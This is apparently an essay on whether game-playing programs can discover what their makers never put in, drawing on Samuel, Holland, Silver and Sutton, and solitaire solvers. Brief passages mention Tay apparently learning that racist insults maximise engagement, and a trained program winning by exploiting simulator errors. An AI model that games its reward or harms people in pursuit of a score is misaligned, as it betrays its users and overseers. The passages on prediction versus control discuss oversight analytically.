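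Shannon's rough formula for chess, which gives a tenth of a point for each available move, shows how such a habit can arise. If each side opens by moving its king's pawn two squares, both have 29 available moves, so neither scores higher on this part of the formula.

If White brings the queen out to h5, White's count rises to 39 and Black's falls to 26, which improves the estimate by 1.3 points, more than the value of a pawn. If White plays the knight to f3 instead, as most good players would, the estimate falls by 0.2 because the knight blocks the queen and a pawn. A program that used this formula without looking further ahead would bring its queen out, though the formula contains no rule for when to move a queen.

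Samuel is right about where the habit of bringing the queen out early comes from, since anyone can check that it follows from the formula by arithmetic. But the habit doesn't fit either of his two kinds of intention. It is hard to call it the programmer's intention, or even a subsidiary one, because the programmer wanted good chess and bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess.

Dennett would say that the program wants its queen out if describing it that way helps people predict its moves. He calls this the intentional stance. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises his view as treating beliefs and intentions as theories that people use to understand how something works, rather than as properties of the thing itself. An opponent can use such a theory without reading any code. Using it doesn't enable the machine to depart from its code, so Dennett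 and Samuel agree that no magic is involved.

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, told a fable about how little a program's code may reveal. Scientists study a box that sends strings of digits to a second box, which responds with a red, green or amber light. They can predict the light for a new string only by running the second box's program on it, and some of them call the colours emergent. The strings turn out to encode sentences, and the second box shows red for true ones and green for false ones. Every step is mechanical, but the scientists miss this pattern until they learn to read the strings as sentences.

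### Must the programmer be smarter than the machine?

Besides tracing behaviour back to code, Samuel (1962) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that to make machines that appear smarter than man, man must be smarter than the machine. He was still quoting this paradox in a talk two decades later. In the same paper he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine is meant to have.

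Samuel's own program makes this view doubtful, because it beat him at checkers. He explained that it won by memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He understood better than the machine how to make a program learn, but that is different from understanding checkers. Turing's plan for educating a machine suggests a larger counterexample, natural selection, which produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Turing compared the design of such a machine to heredity, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

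Samuel also admitted a possible exception. He told Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But the article's own figures, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give a total of about $10.5 billion.

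Samuel's exception, that a complex enough machine might act independently, matters more than the odds he gave it. In 1960 he had written as though logic ruled out a machine having a will of its own, but the exception makes the question partly one of engineering. Samuel replied that people could build such a machine only by understanding thinking better, and that their control over it would grow with their understanding. He offered no evidence that control and understanding must grow together.

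Samuel had few learning machines on which to base this view. In his later talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he called computers "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them how. He also complained that learning was still hardly noticeable in AI systems, and was embarrassed by how much space a standard handbook gave to his own work from twenty years before.

### Where Samuel and Wiener agree

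In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on an early paper by Wiener about automatic machinery. Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted this in a draft dated 3 March. In the version he sent the next day, Samuel (1981) added that computers had become more complex but Wiener's conclusion was still valid.

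It is odd that Samuel endorses this sentence while calling Wiener's later fears largely unjustified, because a machine that embodies human stupidity can do a great deal of harm without a will. Wiener's bottle factory and the monkey's paw both go wrong because they obey, and Samuel found that obedience reassuring. His argument does count against Wiener's looser talk of machines dominating people.

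Samuel was right that a program's moves can be explained without magic, and that his checkers program had no aims beyond those his instructions gave it. But a programmer may still be unable to foresee what the instructions will produce, or to control it. Prediction and control are separate, because a person can switch off a machine whose moves are unpredictable, or predict exactly what a machine will do but be too slow to stop it. Samuel could correct his program because it played slowly and printed its weights, and writing a program doesn't guarantee either of these.

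### What would count against the view

A surprising strategy is not evidence against Samuel's view, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them. If "put in" includes every consequence of the code, the training and the random numbers, no strategy could be evidence against his view. But the view would then give people no reason to expect machines to be safe or predictable.

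His more specific claims could turn out to be wrong. If a program on sound hardware played differently when someone repeated a run with everything that could affect it unchanged, its play would contain something nobody had put in. Hardly anyone expects that. The claim about will would be in doubt if a machine kept pursuing an aim that its programmers had replaced, and nothing in its instructions or training could explain this. That would be hard to establish, because a defender of Samuel could always suggest an undiscovered cause in the training.

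Samuel's claim about understanding is the easiest to test. It is false if people can build a program that plays better than they do, in ways they cannot explain, without first understanding the game or the program any better. He also claimed that control grows with understanding, but that would not help anyone in this position, because the program's skill would have grown while their understanding had not.

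## Holland's view that simple rules are a source of discovery

Samuel's checkers program strongly influenced his friend John Holland, but the two men drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Samuel insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, while Holland looked for systems in which "more comes out than was put in".

Holland was a computer scientist best known for inventing genetic algorithms, programs that improve their solutions by combining the better ones and discarding the worse. His 1998 book *Emergence: From Chaos to Order* treats board games as the model case of how a few rules can produce a large and orderly world. Emergence in rule-governed systems, he wrote, "comes close to being the obverse of reduction". Reduction explains a pattern by its parts, while studying emergence means starting from the parts and working out which patterns they will form. So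 the two friends agreed that every step inside the program was mechanical, but they differed over whether consequences that nobody had worked out count as something new.

### Mechanisms wired together

Holland wanted one definition to cover games, learning programs and scientific models. Its smallest unit is a mechanism, which the economist Kenneth Arrow (1999), in *Much coming from little*, describes as a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs, and rules that determine the next state from the current state and the inputs:

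$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

Here *s* is the state, *x* is the input and *f* is the transition rule. A constrained generating procedure is a collection of mechanisms in which the states of some are inputs to others. With two mechanisms, *a* and *b*, it looks like this:

$$a_{t+1} = f(a_t, b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = g(b_t, a_t)$$

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the name "constrained generating procedure" in a 1998 review, *Game Rules, or, Emergence according to Holland*. The procedure is generating because it produces sequences of states, like the moves of a game. It is constrained because the connections limit what each part can do.

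In the game of 21 counters, the pile is a mechanism. Its state is a number from 0 to 21, its input is the number of counters a player removes, and its rule is subtraction. Each player is also a mechanism, taking the size of the pile as input and producing a move. The pile limits which moves are possible, since a player can't take three counters from a pile of two, and each move determines the pile's next size. Chess works the same way, with the position as the state and a move as the input.

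Holland showed in detail that Samuel's program fits too. The program kept a running figure *C* for each term in its formula. The state is *C* and a count of how often the term has come up, the input is plus or minus one, and the transition rule is Samuel's averaging formula. The values of *C* set the weights, which affect the moves, and the moves lead to positions that supply the next corrections.

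Holland also defined a version in which the wiring can change as the procedure runs. Samuel's program arguably did this when it replaced a term in its formula. According to Shalizi, changeable wiring adds no computing power but makes many systems easier to understand.

The definition of a constrained generating procedure is broad enough to include a kitchen timer, so meeting it is no reason to expect anything interesting.

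### Patterns that no rule mentions

In chess, a knight forks two pieces when it attacks both at once. The rules describe how a knight moves and let each player make one move per turn. The fork follows from these two rules together, because the opponent can usually rescue only one of the pieces.

Pawn formations arise in a similar way. A pawn captures diagonally forward, so pawns in a diagonal chain guard one another, while a pawn with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files needs a more valuable piece to guard it. Shannon put some of this knowledge into a formula with a half-point penalty for weak pawns.

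Holland argued that such patterns obey higher-level rules. An example would be "a fork usually wins a piece." Higher-level rules can never contradict the rules of the game, but knowing them saves a player much calculation.

The patterns also combine. A player might give up a rook to draw the enemy king onto a square where a knight can fork it and the queen. The player already knows the fork and does not have to work it out again. Holland called such patterns building blocks, and thought most inventions, such as the internal combustion engine, were new combinations of familiar ones. He called actions that achieve a lot with little effort "lever points", and his examples were a pin in chess and a vaccine. He admitted that people mostly find lever points by trial and error.

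Samuel's program is a weaker example of this than it first appears. Samuel named the patterns himself when he wrote the list of 38 terms, and the program only learned which ones mattered. Tony Curzon Price, who reviewed the book, called these ready-made categories "ex machina".

Holland's answer was a second model, a network of artificial neurons that learns to recognise triangles. Its eye shifts to another corner whenever the network's activity stops changing much. Triangles of different sizes and orientations set off different firing patterns, which then set off patterns that are more alike. Curzon Price imagined joining the two models so that a checkers program could find its own categories. Programs such as AlphaZero later did roughly this.

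The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, is an example without players. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that reappears after four steps in the same shape, one square further along a diagonal. Conway's rules do not include movement, and no cell moves. Yet anyone who has noticed the glider can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, provided it meets nothing on the way.

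Holland was most interested in patterns that let people skip steps. His idea of emergence therefore differs from Bedau's, in which emergent patterns can be worked out only by simulation.

### Which patterns count as emergent

Holland proved that any constrained generating procedure can serve as a single mechanism in a larger procedure. He wanted to call these composite mechanisms the emergent objects. Shalizi objects that any combination of parts makes a composite mechanism, however ugly its behaviour, whereas an emergent object should be simpler to describe than its components. Holland had no rule for picking out the right composites, and Shalizi says he openly admitted this.

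Holland's treatment of the glider shows how serious the problem is. He grouped the cells of the Game of Life into blocks large enough to hold a glider, and conceded that the description of a block could be very large. A four-by-four block, just big enough to hold a glider through its cycle, has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible states.

The block's next state also depends on the 20 cells around it, so a complete table of its behaviour needs 2³⁶ lines, about 69 billion, compared with 512 for a single cell. Only 64 of the block's states consist of a glider and nothing else, and the definition does not distinguish them from the thousands that are clutter.

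In 2007 Holland answered a related question by pointing out that no sharp line separates a few grains of sand from a pile, and that scientists study life without an exact boundary for it. This is a fair reply to complaints about borderline cases, but Shalizi's more basic complaint is that Holland's definition does not distinguish even a clear case, such as a glider, from a random jumble.

Holland also suggested looking for patterns that persist, since these often allow a simpler description at a higher level. This works for gliders in Conway's Game of Life but less well for chess, where a fork may last only one move. Persistent patterns can also be uninteresting, as when a stretch of Conway's grid stays empty forever.

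Games offer a better test because they have a goal. When Holland later described the patterns in chess, one of his conditions was that they "greatly influence the possibility of winning". Researchers can check this by asking whether players who know a pattern win more often, or with less calculation, than players who don't. The Game of Life has no winner, so its patterns can't be tested this way.

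This fixes the account for games, but it also means that discoveries come from the goal as much as from the rules of movement. A pattern that wins at ordinary checkers may lose at give-away checkers, which has the same moves but the opposite goal.

Arrow had a different doubt: he thought the behaviour of complex systems very often has no simple description, even in a new vocabulary. His example was forecasting the weather more than a week ahead. He accepted that such descriptions often do exist, as when meteorologists speak of fronts instead of molecules. If some games have no simple description, a program could play them superbly and people could still learn no building blocks from it.

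### Small discoveries stacked on one another

The best-known modern version of Holland's view comes from David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2020 interview in which he described self-play as a creative process. The program constantly tries new strategies and starts using those that work well. Silver called each such step a "micro discovery" and said that after millions of them the program can arrive at ideas that no person has had.

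The formula that chess players use for ratings shows how much small gains could add up to. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

An improvement of one point raises the expected score against the previous version from 50 per cent to 50.14 per cent, which nobody would notice in a single game. A thousand such improvements raise the expected score against the original version to 99.7 per cent.

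The calculation assumes that the gains accumulate, but they don't always. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. After three improvements, it is back where it started. Silver's account applies only to games where beating the previous version usually means playing better in general.

Silver thought Go was such a game. He cited AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, which rediscovered the standard corner sequences human players use and then dropped some of them for its own. Such corner sequences are building blocks in Holland's sense.

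Dharna and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that programs which learn from reward can produce new knowledge, because they keep whatever scores well, whether or not a person has ever done it. This is their reply to critics of AI, who often say that a trained model can only fill in the gaps between its examples. The paper's 26 anecdotes are good evidence that such discoveries happen but poor evidence of how often, because they were collected for being surprising.

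### The argument from experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, extended the argument well beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that a program can become competent at many things by imitating people, but theorems and inventions that nobody has produced yet are not in the data. To go further, a program needs data that improves as the program does, and they argue that only its own experience can supply this.

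Silver and Sutton imagine that a program trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, as people then did. People got past such beliefs by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think programs must do the same or become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If a rater doesn't see the merit of an idea, the model learns to avoid that idea, so the model cannot get far beyond the rater. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a recipe program from whether people enjoyed the cake. Ashby's proposed chess machine relied on the same idea.

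Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive, but a proof checker is much like a referee, applying fixed rules and giving a definite verdict. AlphaProof also began with human proofs, so it supports adding experience to human data more than replacing that data.

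Silver and Sutton admit that the programs that mastered simulated games "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. They suggest using a second network to set the reward according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, this network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps, then change how it combines them if the user is unhappy with the results.

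This relies on the user noticing a problem in time, and Wiener worried that people might not. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when programs pursue long-term goals on their own, and that programs that no longer reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. They reply that people can often correct a bad reward step by step, though this isn't guaranteed to work.

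Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six people it added in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

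Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will have no pre-training at all, which goes further than AlphaProof did. Their investment reflects what they expect, and is not evidence that the method works outside games.

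Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, whose programs are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any program or simulator, so a program's model of it always needs updating. The hypothesis fits awkwardly with Holland's starting point, the board game, which is a small world whose rules can be written on a page.

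### What the view predicts

Holland and Silver's view implies that a system with a clear goal and room to explore will keep producing useful ideas that people haven't had. Earlier examples suggest some limits. The game of 21 counters contains only one good idea, so a program that has found it has nothing left to discover. The game must be large enough for a program to keep finding new ideas.

Nim is harder to reconcile with Holland's view. Zhou and Riis's program had a clear goal and plenty of room to explore, yet it failed with seven heaps. The small discoveries Silver describes help only if each one improves play a little, and working out part of a parity calculation is no better than guessing.

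In large games, Holland's view would be in doubt if self-taught programs only rediscovered what experts already knew, or if they won only by calculating further ahead. It would gain support if human players used the programs' ideas to win more games without a computer calculating for them.

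## The view that games are a special case

Holland and Silver treated games as models of discovery in general. Other researchers think games are too unusual for that, and that a surprising move on a board is poor evidence of what a program would do in a hospital or a company. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Some of the best material for this view comes from people who spent years programming games, beginning with Samuel.

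### Samuel's five conditions

Samuel preferred checkers to "a problem taken from life" because a game removes many complications of detail. He listed five conditions that make an activity suitable for studying how machines learn:

1. Nobody knows a method that guarantees a win or a draw, and the game tree is too large to search completely.
2. There is a definite goal, and people know at least one intermediate goal that helps to reach it. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and being ahead in pieces helps.
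3. The rules are definite, and people know them.
4. People have enough knowledge of the activity to measure the program's progress against.
5. Many people are familiar with the activity, so they can understand what the program is doing.

The game of 21 counters fails the first condition. Samuel admitted that many problems of economic importance fail the third. A program could in principle learn the rules too, but he thought that complication might well wait.

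Samuel wrote that the principles he had tested were "of course" applicable to many other situations, so he did not conclude that games are a special case. His conditions describe a good experiment, and a program may still be able to learn a task that does not meet all of them.

The last two conditions also depend more on the audience than on the program. Chess players can recognise a strange opening move because they have centuries of games to compare it with. If a program found an equally strange way to schedule deliveries, perhaps nobody would know enough to be surprised. So many of the famous examples may come from games partly because so many experts are watching.

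Games have other advantages that Samuel did not list, and exact scoring is the most obvious. A chess program only has to win, while a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when it is unsure what will happen. Nobody has a short formula for all of that. David Wilkins of the research institute SRI made a similar point about research itself in a panel, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). He said that in work on understanding language it can be hard to tell whether the latest thesis is an improvement, whereas chess gives precise answers.

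A program can also lose a game many times without doing any harm, whereas a car cannot learn by crashing hundreds of thousands of times. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the backgammon program TD-Gammon played about 300,000 games against itself in a month. That is about three times as many as most backgammon masters play in a lifetime.

Wilkins listed several difficulties that researchers can ignore in chess, among them noise, failed actions and novel phenomena. A robot may drop what it is holding, but a chess program that decides to move its bishop always succeeds.

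### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

Researchers often compare chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod made the comparison in the mid-1960s to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, took it up and credited Kronrod. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) imagined someone telling a geneticist in 1910 to study elephants instead because they are more useful. The geneticist could have replied that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, are cheap to feed, and fit in a bottle by the thousand.

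This argument treats the unusual simplicity of games as a reason to study them. McCarthy hoped that chess would reveal ways of thinking that people also use on other problems, much as geneticists studied fruit flies to learn about heredity in general. He had little interest in better chess players for their own sake.

By 1989 McCarthy thought computer chess had failed in this role, because sportsmen and makers of chess machines had taken it over and neither group had much reason to publish its methods. In *AI as Sport*, written just after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

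McCarthy described two techniques that the field had lost. Early chess programs set aside unpromising moves without examining them, as people do. Programmers abandoned this around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves and faster computers could examine every move. One early Soviet program also recorded when a move had failed in a similar position and skipped it, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.

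People also divide a position into parts and think about each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of the time could not have searched it deeply.

He also described an endgame in which only the two kings and one white pawn can move. White needs to walk its king around a blocked chain of pawns and capture one of them. Black's king has to stay within a set of eight squares to stop the white pawn from becoming a queen, so a person can ignore the black king's exact moves and see that White will capture the pawn in the chain in at most ten moves.

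If White's king starts further away and needs 14 moves, the plan is no harder for a person to find, but a program has to look eight plies further. In 1989 several chess programs solved the original position in three to twenty seconds, all by brute force and without the idea that makes the right move easy to find.

McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, suggested changing the contests by asking programs to solve critical positions while examining as few continuations as possible. Wilkins went further and proposed giving programs the rules of a new game at the start of the match, so that nobody could tune them for it beforehand. That would test whether a program's skill extends beyond one game, though the program would still be playing by exact rules.

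### Whether chess led the field astray

In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess did lasting damage. He points out that the fruit fly shaped genetics too. It suited the study of how parents pass on traits, and geneticists neglected how embryos develop. He argues that chess similarly drew researchers toward deep search and away from other methods.

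Shannon had described two kinds of chess program, one that examines every move to a certain depth and one that follows only promising lines. He preferred the second but explained in detail only how to build the first. Minimax search was easy to program and hard to break, and one 1976 chess program fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. Faster computers also made such programs stronger without any new ideas. Ensmenger writes that minimax dominated computer chess competitions by the end of the 1960s.

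Chess also had ratings, tournaments and a standard notation, so researchers could show progress every year. People working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable to show their funders. Ensmenger thinks choosing Go instead of chess might have taken research in a very different direction.

His evidence is stronger for computer chess than for artificial intelligence as a whole. According to the Computer History Museum, other researchers built expert systems from the 1960s, which relied on large stores of human knowledge and much less on search. Expert systems supported many companies in the 1980s, and by the time Kasparov lost, chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the wider field. If that account is right, chess is unlikely to have set the field's direction.

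Geneticists later used the fruit fly to study wild populations, but Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had "no such second act". AlphaZero has since given it one, by learning chess with a method that also worked for Go and shogi. Kasparov cites AlphaZero as evidence that chess is still a "laboratory of cognition". The complaint about deep search therefore applies much better to Deep Blue than to programs that learn.

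### The need for a perfect simulator

Learning programs also depend on a computer being able to simulate the game exactly. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that superhuman chess programs have misled people, because chess has perfect information and simple, deterministic rules. But programs that learned by self-play also do very well at backgammon, which has dice, and poker, which has hidden cards. A computer can simulate all three games exactly.

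Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results had come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulated robot arm can learn basic physics, but simulators miss details of how surfaces touch, so the arm needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. A simulated road may leave out a bird that flies straight at the car's camera. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also saw a huge difference between a true model of an environment and one that a program has estimated.

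Small errors in a simulator matter because they accumulate. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step right in only 45 per cent of 80-step sequences, which are about the length of a chess game (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Training can make the problem worse, since a program searching for winning strategies may settle on one that wins only because the simulator is wrong.

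This is a good reason to doubt that self-play will work as well outside games. It doesn't show that other ways of learning will fail, and an imperfect simulator may be good enough for a task.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known recent case that progress outside games will be slower. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species.

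Narayanan explains how this applies to games in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He says that programs can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while a program makes its mistakes.

He treats the consequences of errors as a separate problem from the difficulty of collecting data. This helps explain why he found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money.

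Narayanan went into more detail in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). A program that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. An employer could use the first program for the tasks it can do, but would find the second of little use. A chess program, though, is still a strong player if it plays brilliantly in seven games out of ten and absurdly in the other three. When Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

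He also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results people can verify. Researchers who rely on benchmarks are "searching under streetlights", looking where results are easy to score. Ensmenger made a similar complaint about chess.

The argument is mainly about how fast AI will change the economy, and it gives less support to the claim that surprises will stay inside games. A program that learns slowly in a real company could still find a strategy that nobody there foresaw. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the speed limit itself, and Cotra worries that companies could train a very flexible system on simulations and their own internal work. People outside would then have little warning of what it could do.

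### Turning other tasks into games

If games are special because they have scores, designers can give other tasks scores too. Tony Marsland, a computer chess researcher at the University of Alberta, suggested this at the 1991 panel. He thought programs that prove theorems or translate languages could compete directly against each other, as chess programs did.

Protein folding is a more recent example. Since 2008, hundreds of thousands of people have played Foldit, an online game that awards points for folding a protein into a stable and feasible shape. Quanta Magazine suggested that a program could learn the same way, by trying to beat its own best score.

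How well treating a problem as a game works depends on how accurately success can be scored. Theorem proving is already close to a game because proof checkers can verify whether a proof is correct. Foldit's score only estimates how a real protein behaves. Translation is even harder to score, which is why Wiener wanted to keep a human translator as critic.

Where no good score exists, a person may have to judge the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own rules of thumb. It depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues think today's self-improving agents still need reliable ways to evaluate their own work.

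But a program doesn't need a good score to surprise people. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to engage people in conversation, and withdrew it in less than a day. Domingos said Tay had discovered that racist insults were the best way to maximise engagement. Tay may just have copied the people who talked to it, so this is weak evidence of a discovery. Still, a poor score seems more likely to make a program's surprises unwelcome than to prevent them. So the special-case view is more plausible as a claim about useful surprises than about surprises in general.

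### What would refute the view

To refute the view, a program would have to find an effective strategy that its makers had not foreseen, in an activity where nobody can list the possible moves or simulate their results. There could be no automatic score, so people would have to judge its success from the consequences. Negotiating a treaty would qualify, but proving a theorem would not, however surprising the proof, because a computer can check it.

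Researchers would also have to show that the program had not copied the idea. Chess players can search records of past games to see whether anyone has played a move before, but most negotiations leave no such record.

Narayanan told Cotra that two developments would count heavily against his speed limit: programs that apply what they learn in games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations of such tasks. She asked about an agent that could reliably plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell, and he said that would be "super convincing". Such an agent would show that programs can be dependable outside games, but it could plan a wedding well without any idea that would be new to a wedding planner.

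Whenever a program masters a task, defenders of the view could say the task was a game, so the view is testable only if they say in advance which tasks lack a good enough score. Narayanan has partly done this by calling creativity the epitome of an unverifiable task. But if nobody can verify creativity, people may also disagree about whether a program has shown it.

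## What search found in solitaire, chess endgames and checkers

The simplest evidence on these four views comes from programs that do not learn. They have the rules of a game and a method of searching, and their instructions do not change as they play. If such a program finds a way of winning that nobody had foreseen, learning cannot be the explanation.

### How often Klondike can be won

Klondike is the solitaire game that Microsoft included with Windows. The player deals 28 cards into seven piles, with only the top card of each pile face up, and draws the other 24 from a stock three at a time. The player wins by moving every card to one of four foundations, one for each suit, in order from ace to king. Within the piles, a card can go on another that is one rank higher and of the opposite colour. Only a king can go into an empty space.

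Blake and Gent (2026) found in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* that 81.945 per cent of Klondike deals are winnable, plus or minus 0.084 percentage points. The best earlier estimate had a margin of about three points. The figure is for the "thoughtful" version, in which the player knows where every card is from the start, so someone who can't see the face-down cards will win less often.

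Their program, Solvitaire, produced estimates to within 0.1 points for 73 variants of 35 games in all. Gent (2024) points out in *Solving Patience and Solitaire Games with Good Old Fashioned AI* that it uses no machine learning or neural networks.

Solvitaire uses depth-first search. It makes one legal move after another until it wins or can reach no new position, then returns to its last choice and tries another move. It stores the positions it has visited so that it does not explore them twice. If it runs out of choices, it has proved that the deal cannot be won. In its main experiment on Klondike, it left only 157 of a million deals unsettled.

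To finish in a reasonable time, the program needs shortcuts that never lose a possible win. One concerns moves to the foundations, which beginners often make whenever they can. This is sometimes a mistake, because the player may later need the moved card in the piles to place another card on it.

Suppose the foundations have reached the eight of clubs, the seven of diamonds, the nine of hearts and the eight of spades, and the ten of hearts is free to move. A player would keep the ten in the piles only to put a black nine on it, and would do that only to put the eight of diamonds on the nine. But those cards can all go straight to the foundations, so Solvitaire moves the ten of hearts there at once and tries no other move. It can't treat the jack of hearts the same way, because the player might still need the jack to hold the ten of spades, with the nine of diamonds on top.

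Programmers had used this rule for years before Blake and Gent proved it, along with another shortcut that limits when the program may move part of a pile. They tested both on 10,000 deals, with a limit of an hour per deal. The program failed to settle 481 deals without the shortcuts and 38 with both.

### A shortcut that was wrong

Another shortcut that looked just as safe was never to take a card back from a foundation immediately after putting it there. Klondike allows this move, but it seems pointless, and neither an early version of Solvitaire nor an existing Klondike program by Matt Birrell tried it.

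Blake and Gent then constructed a deal in which the only way to win is to move a card to its foundation and straight back. The player moves the three of clubs to its foundation, which turns up the four of hearts underneath. The player must bring the three back and put it on the four. The two of hearts can now go on the three, which uncovers the five of clubs. The player can then move the four of hearts and everything on it onto the five.

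Two sets of programmers failed to anticipate this strategy and wrote code that mistakenly ruled it out. Blake and Gent ran Birrell's program and their own on the same 50,000 deals and checked the disagreements by hand. They believe Birrell's program wrongly reported six winnable deals as impossible because of this error or others.

Rule changes can also have surprising effects when combined. If players may build on any suit and put any card into a space, 99.923 per cent of deals are winnable. Letting only kings into spaces lowers this by less than 0.1 percentage points, and requiring alternate colours lowers it by about 5, but both restrictions together lower it by 18.

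Some of the solutions a program finds are too long to be useful to a player. In the solitaire game Beleaguered Castle, the first solution Solvitaire found to one deal was more than 190 million moves long. Blake and Gent note that there may well be a solution 190 moves long, but the program stops at the first one it finds.

Solvitaire can also miss a pattern that a person would see at a glance. In one variant of Klondike, any suit can go on any other but nothing can go into a space. If a king lies on the queen of its own suit, the deal is hopeless, because the king can't move until the queen is on the foundation, and the queen can't move until the king does. The program doesn't check for this, so it may have to try billions of sequences of moves. It failed to settle more than 97 per cent of a million deals of this variant.

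### Rollouts

Solvitaire tries to prove whether a win exists, whereas Yan, Diaconis and colleagues (2004), in *Solitaire*, wanted a program that would play well. They started with a weak strategy that gave five points for moving a card from the piles to a foundation, five for moving one from the stock to the piles, and minus ten for bringing one back from a foundation. A few rules broke ties, for example by favouring a move that uncovered a pile with many face-down cards. This strategy won 13.05 per cent of its games.

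They improved it with rollouts. Before each move, the program tries every legal move and plays out the rest of the game with the simple strategy. If any of these games ends in a win, the program makes the move that led to it. Otherwise it makes the simple strategy's move. Because thoughtful solitaire has no unknown cards, a winning line found this way also works in the real game.

The improved strategy can then replace the simple one in a new round of rollouts, and so on. Yan and colleagues compared the results with those of a former president of the American Mathematical Society, who had spent years on the game and carefully recorded 2,000 attempts.

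| Player | Games won | Games played | Average time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 36.6% | 2,000 | 20 minutes |
| Simple strategy | 13.05% | 10,000 | 0.021 seconds |
| One round of rollouts | 31.20% | 10,000 | 0.67 seconds |
| Two rounds | 47.60% | 10,000 | 7.13 seconds |
| Three rounds | 56.83% | 10,000 | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| Four rounds | 60.51% | 1,000 | 18 minutes 7 seconds |
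| Five rounds | 70.20% | 200 | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The last figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points because it comes from only 200 games, but even the bottom of that range is far above the expert's result. These rates can't be compared directly with Solvitaire's 81.945 per cent because Yan and colleagues required players to move all the face-up cards in a pile together.

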